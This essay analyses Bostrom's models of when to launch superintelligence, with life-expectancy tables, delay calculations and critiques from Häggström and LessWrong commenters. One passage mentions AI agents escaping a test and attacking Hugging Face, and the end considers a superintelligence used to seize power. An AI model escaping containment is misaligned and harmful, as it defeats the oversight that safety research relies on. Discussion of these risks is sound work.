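If a ban lasted until enhanced children had grown up, many of the people who agreed to it would die before it ended. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts those deaths against waiting and tries to work out what length of delay would benefit people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people intended could cure most of these causes, so he doesn't consider a world without one safe either.

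Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die soon without it. Waiting for a better surgeon may help, but the patient could die in the meantime.

Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view throughout, counting only people who already exist. He also sets aside questions he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds.

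### Launch now or never

Suppose people must either launch a superintelligence today or never build one. Let P be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, L1 the average remaining life expectancy if it succeeds, and L0 the expectancy without it. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − P) × L1 > L0

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He bases L1 on healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, who have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk that low for life, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). The condition becomes (1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, which holds whenever P is below about 97%.

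When a LessWrong reader took the 97% figure to mean that such a risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that this would be highly misleading, because the model shows only when average life expectancy rises and leaves out much of what matters. He points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even though the bet would not lower their life expectancy.

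The figure also depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

### Waiting for safety research

People could also launch later, after more research had made the technology safer. Bostrom's second model has four quantities:

- m0, the yearly death rate before the launch, is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400.
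- p0 is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
- r measures how fast research reduces that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

The average person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens after t years, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

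Suppose the risk today is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 45%, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch still rises, from 50% to about 54%, so the wait is worthwhile. Later on, a tenth of a smaller risk is a smaller gain, while just as large a share of people die each year. Eventually the two balance, when the risk has fallen to

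(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

With these numbers, that level is about 19%. It takes 9.4 years to get there from 50% and eight months from 20%. If the risk starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

The model's exit condition is therefore more exact than that of any of the bans and treaties, but it would permit a launch with almost a one in five chance of killing everyone. A government couldn't apply the condition directly, because nobody knows how to measure the risk or how quickly research reduces it.

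The wait should be longest when the starting risk is very high and research lowers it slowly but steadily. If the risk halved every year, people should wait until it reached about 3%, but this would take only 3.9 years from 50%. If it fell by just 1% a year, a 50% risk would justify no wait, because too many people would die in the meantime for such a small improvement.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

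Bostrom then makes the people in the model more realistic, one change at a time. The table shows the best delay in three cases. Each column also includes the changes from the columns to its left.

| Risk today, and how fast it falls | Timing model | Future years discounted at 3% | Life twice as good after the launch | Extra years worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
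| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95%, falling 1% a year | 31.4 years | 92.9 years | 44.2 years | 46.3 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years for the first entry in the bottom row. A reader who reprogrammed the model noticed that it should be 31.4, and Bostrom's formula confirms this.)

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further off it is. Most of the 1,400 years are far off, so they lose much of their value, while the danger of dying soon matters almost as much as before. People who discount should therefore wait longer.

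A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if life became 10,000 times better, people would want to survive to enjoy it, so they would still wait whenever research was reducing the risk quickly enough. When the improvement is large, impatience can also change from a reason to wait into a reason to hurry, because people dislike waiting for the better life.

The last column reflects that ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom borrows a typical figure from health economics, under which doubling the amount of life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but would still launch at a risk of about 18% in the first case, 21% in the second and 60% in the third.

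Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the people who are worst off, but doesn't calculate a new delay. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them would die before the odds improved. Giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best delay.

Bostrom examines one view that would lengthen the wait considerably. On this view, a life is complete at about 70 years, so dying younger is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from an early launch of superintelligence. Bostrom replies that people lose interest in extreme old age because of illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence could remove. He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month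 of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't answer McKibben, who thought that even a healthy life would lose its meaning if it never ended.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system instead of studying weaker ones, and could use its help. For illustration, he assumes that the risk would fall at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

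If AGI existed today and carried a 50% risk, the best pause before using it widely would be 1.3 years, just long enough to get the rapid early gains in safety. The risk would fall to about 26%. The best pause would be under four months if the risk started at 5%, and a little over six years if it started at 80% or more.

Now suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, and that the risk, 50% today, would fall by 5% a year until then. In Bostrom's model, if people could choose any schedule, the best one would be to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, with a 26% risk. If they took ten years to build AGI and then paused, the risk would be about 16%, but more than a fifth of the people now alive would have died before AGI arrived.

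Bostrom accepts that nobody has that much control, but he sums up the general lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move fast towards AGI and be ready to slow down just before deploying it. MIRI's treaty would stop them much earlier, so Bostrom's advice is closer to the careful advance that the treaty's critics prefer.

Bostrom also models safety tests, which riskier systems fail more often. With tests, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch based on the evidence, rather than a fixed date. In one scenario where AGI arrives in five years, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. He adds that tests are worth little unless the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

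The case for a late pause depends on researchers being able to study a dangerous system without it escaping. This is far from certain, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test. The case also depends on the leading developer being far enough ahead to pause. Bostrom says that any current lead is only a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses he calculates.

He still prefers that a leading company pause alone, if it can, because competitors would eventually catch up and end the pause. An international ban could last longer, but he fears it would become permanent because the work could not continue anywhere else. He compares the authorities to a swimmer who keeps meaning to get into cold water but always puts it off. Even officials with consistent preferences might keep postponing the launch if those in charge were always healthy people with decades left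 to live.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early, exempting the military, or moving the work to less careful countries. One LessWrong reader objected that most of these are ways of failing to pause, and that a real global pause would end when the world agreed to end it. This reply is fair on exemptions and cheating but weaker against the fear that a pause would become permanent, because under an agreement like MIRI's one government could keep the pause in place forever by withholding its consent.

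### The same ban on the total view

More than 20 years earlier, Bostrom had considered how delay affects everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste*, published in 2003 and online in 2009, he observed that each year of delay in settling space prevents a huge number of happy lives. He concluded that utilitarians should nevertheless try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible, because extinction would eliminate the whole of a very long future and a delay only a tiny part of it.

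If space could support the same population for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about 10 million years.

Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk, and a 50-year ban would reduce it to 1%. The table shows the life expectancies that Bostrom's timing model gives without discounting or the later changes.

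| | Launch today | Launch after a 50-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| Expected remaining years for people now alive | 1,120 | 426 |
| Chance that humanity survives the launch | 80% | 99% |

Two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about this ban. Someone who holds the limited person-affecting view should oppose it, because only about 29% of the people now alive would live to see it end. Someone who holds the total view should support it, because the extra 19 percentage points in humanity's chance of survival matter far more than a 50-year delay. If other dangers added a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, that chance would still be about 94% under the ban.

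### Whether future people can be left out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Häggström regards Bostrom as one of the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, and the paper shocked him. He called its statement of scope "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom say that he only worked out what one ethical view implies, while policymakers conclude that they should hurry.

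Bostrom answered similar complaints in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or the one he would endorse overall. He thought its implications were worth knowing because it might be one part of a better view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories share the votes. He had studied the interests of future people in earlier papers. He also wrote in the paper that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

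This is a reasonable defence of the research, but Häggström's complaint about its presentation has some merit. The paper concludes that surgery is "the appropriate analogy", without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. Unlike a failed operation, which kills one patient, a failed superintelligence could also prevent every later generation from existing.

One commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way, they would have staked humanity's survival on any slim hope of immortality, and people today would probably not exist. The commenter added that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if those already alive stayed happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so the total view describes their behaviour even less well. But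 a government can care much more about its own citizens and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

Another reader tested how much a little concern for future people would change the result. The reader used the timing model with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 more years to 1,008, and the best delay would grow from eight months to 11 years, when the risk would be about 6%. Across all the cases in Bostrom's table for this model, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years, and often by ten to 20. If people gave up half their life expectancy, every delay would be at least 28 years.

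This seriously weakens any argument for haste that relies on the paper. Most people who care mainly about the living probably also care a little about what comes afterwards, and in this model that is enough to justify waiting about a decade, though not a permanent ban.

### What people want besides longer lives

People alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit mentioned that they also want happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. He thought Bostrom's calculation resembled deciding on surgery without asking the patient.

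Bostrom had considered love of family in the paper. An old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, so he expected these wishes to roughly cancel out. He told Kulveit that AI could help people understand the world, which is already a mystery to most of them. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had postponed.

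The first reply works for relatives who are already alive, but not for hopes of future grandchildren, since the unborn have no wishes that could balance those hopes. It is uncertain how strong such hopes are. A commenter who defended Bostrom cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

Häggström doubted that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's bargain. He thought most would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly applies here too. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but that someone can still work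 out the odds beforehand, regardless of who should decide about AI.

A majority vote would not settle the matter for everyone, because people who are dying could be outvoted. One commenter compared a ban to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Another replied that slowing research fails to provide a benefit but doesn't harm anyone, just as a scientist who retires before finding a cure doesn't injure the patients. A ban falls between these cases, since it stops research by force but does so to protect other people from it.

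### How much depends on very long lives

A LessWrong reader called 1,400 years arbitrary and argued that with a million or a billion years, the answer would have been "launch immediately" in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He said his later models would not lead to an immediate launch in all ordinary cases, even if people lived for a billion years.

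The same is true of the basic timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, raising life expectancy after the launch from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Most of the reason to hurry is that people die before the launch, and their death rate doesn't depend on how long survivors would live afterwards.

The best delay changes more if superintelligence extends life by much less. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the best delay for a 20% risk falling by a tenth each year would grow from eight months to almost 11 years. The case for haste therefore requires superintelligence to do far more than cure a few diseases, though not to give people lives of 1,400 years.

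Another commenter asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that medicine would greatly extend life without AGI. His paper models the consequences of such a breakthrough but not its likelihood. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, they might sensibly wait 50 years for a safer launch. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that progress against ageing had been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. If Aguirre's AI tools could extend life, they would make a long ban on AGI much less harmful to the people living under it.

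### Who would bear the risk and who would benefit

Average life expectancy does not show how the years are distributed among people. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received the treatments. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, which in Bostrom's simplest model would justify a risk of only about 1 in 80,000.

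The calculation is more troubling in a less extreme case, where a tenth of humanity gains 1,400 years and everyone else keeps 40. The average would be 176 years and the break-even risk about 77%, so nine people in ten would face a large risk of death and gain nothing. Bostrom's weighting for the worst off doesn't solve this problem, because he assumes that they share in the benefits. He acknowledges that some countries and individuals could gain more than others, but doesn't examine this in the paper.

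Another commenter objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. On that reading, the simplest model would treat a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, although it would at least leave survivors who could have descendants.

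Bostrom replied that choosing people by lottery and killing them may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. He also pointed out that the lottery gives people very unequal outcomes, which some think unfair even when everyone had the same chance. Both are good reasons to reject the lottery, but neither makes a high risk of killing everyone easier to accept.

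Another objection was that some outcomes may be worse than death. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Any real chance of that would lower the risk people should accept, but a longer delay would help only if it also made such a seizure of power less likely.
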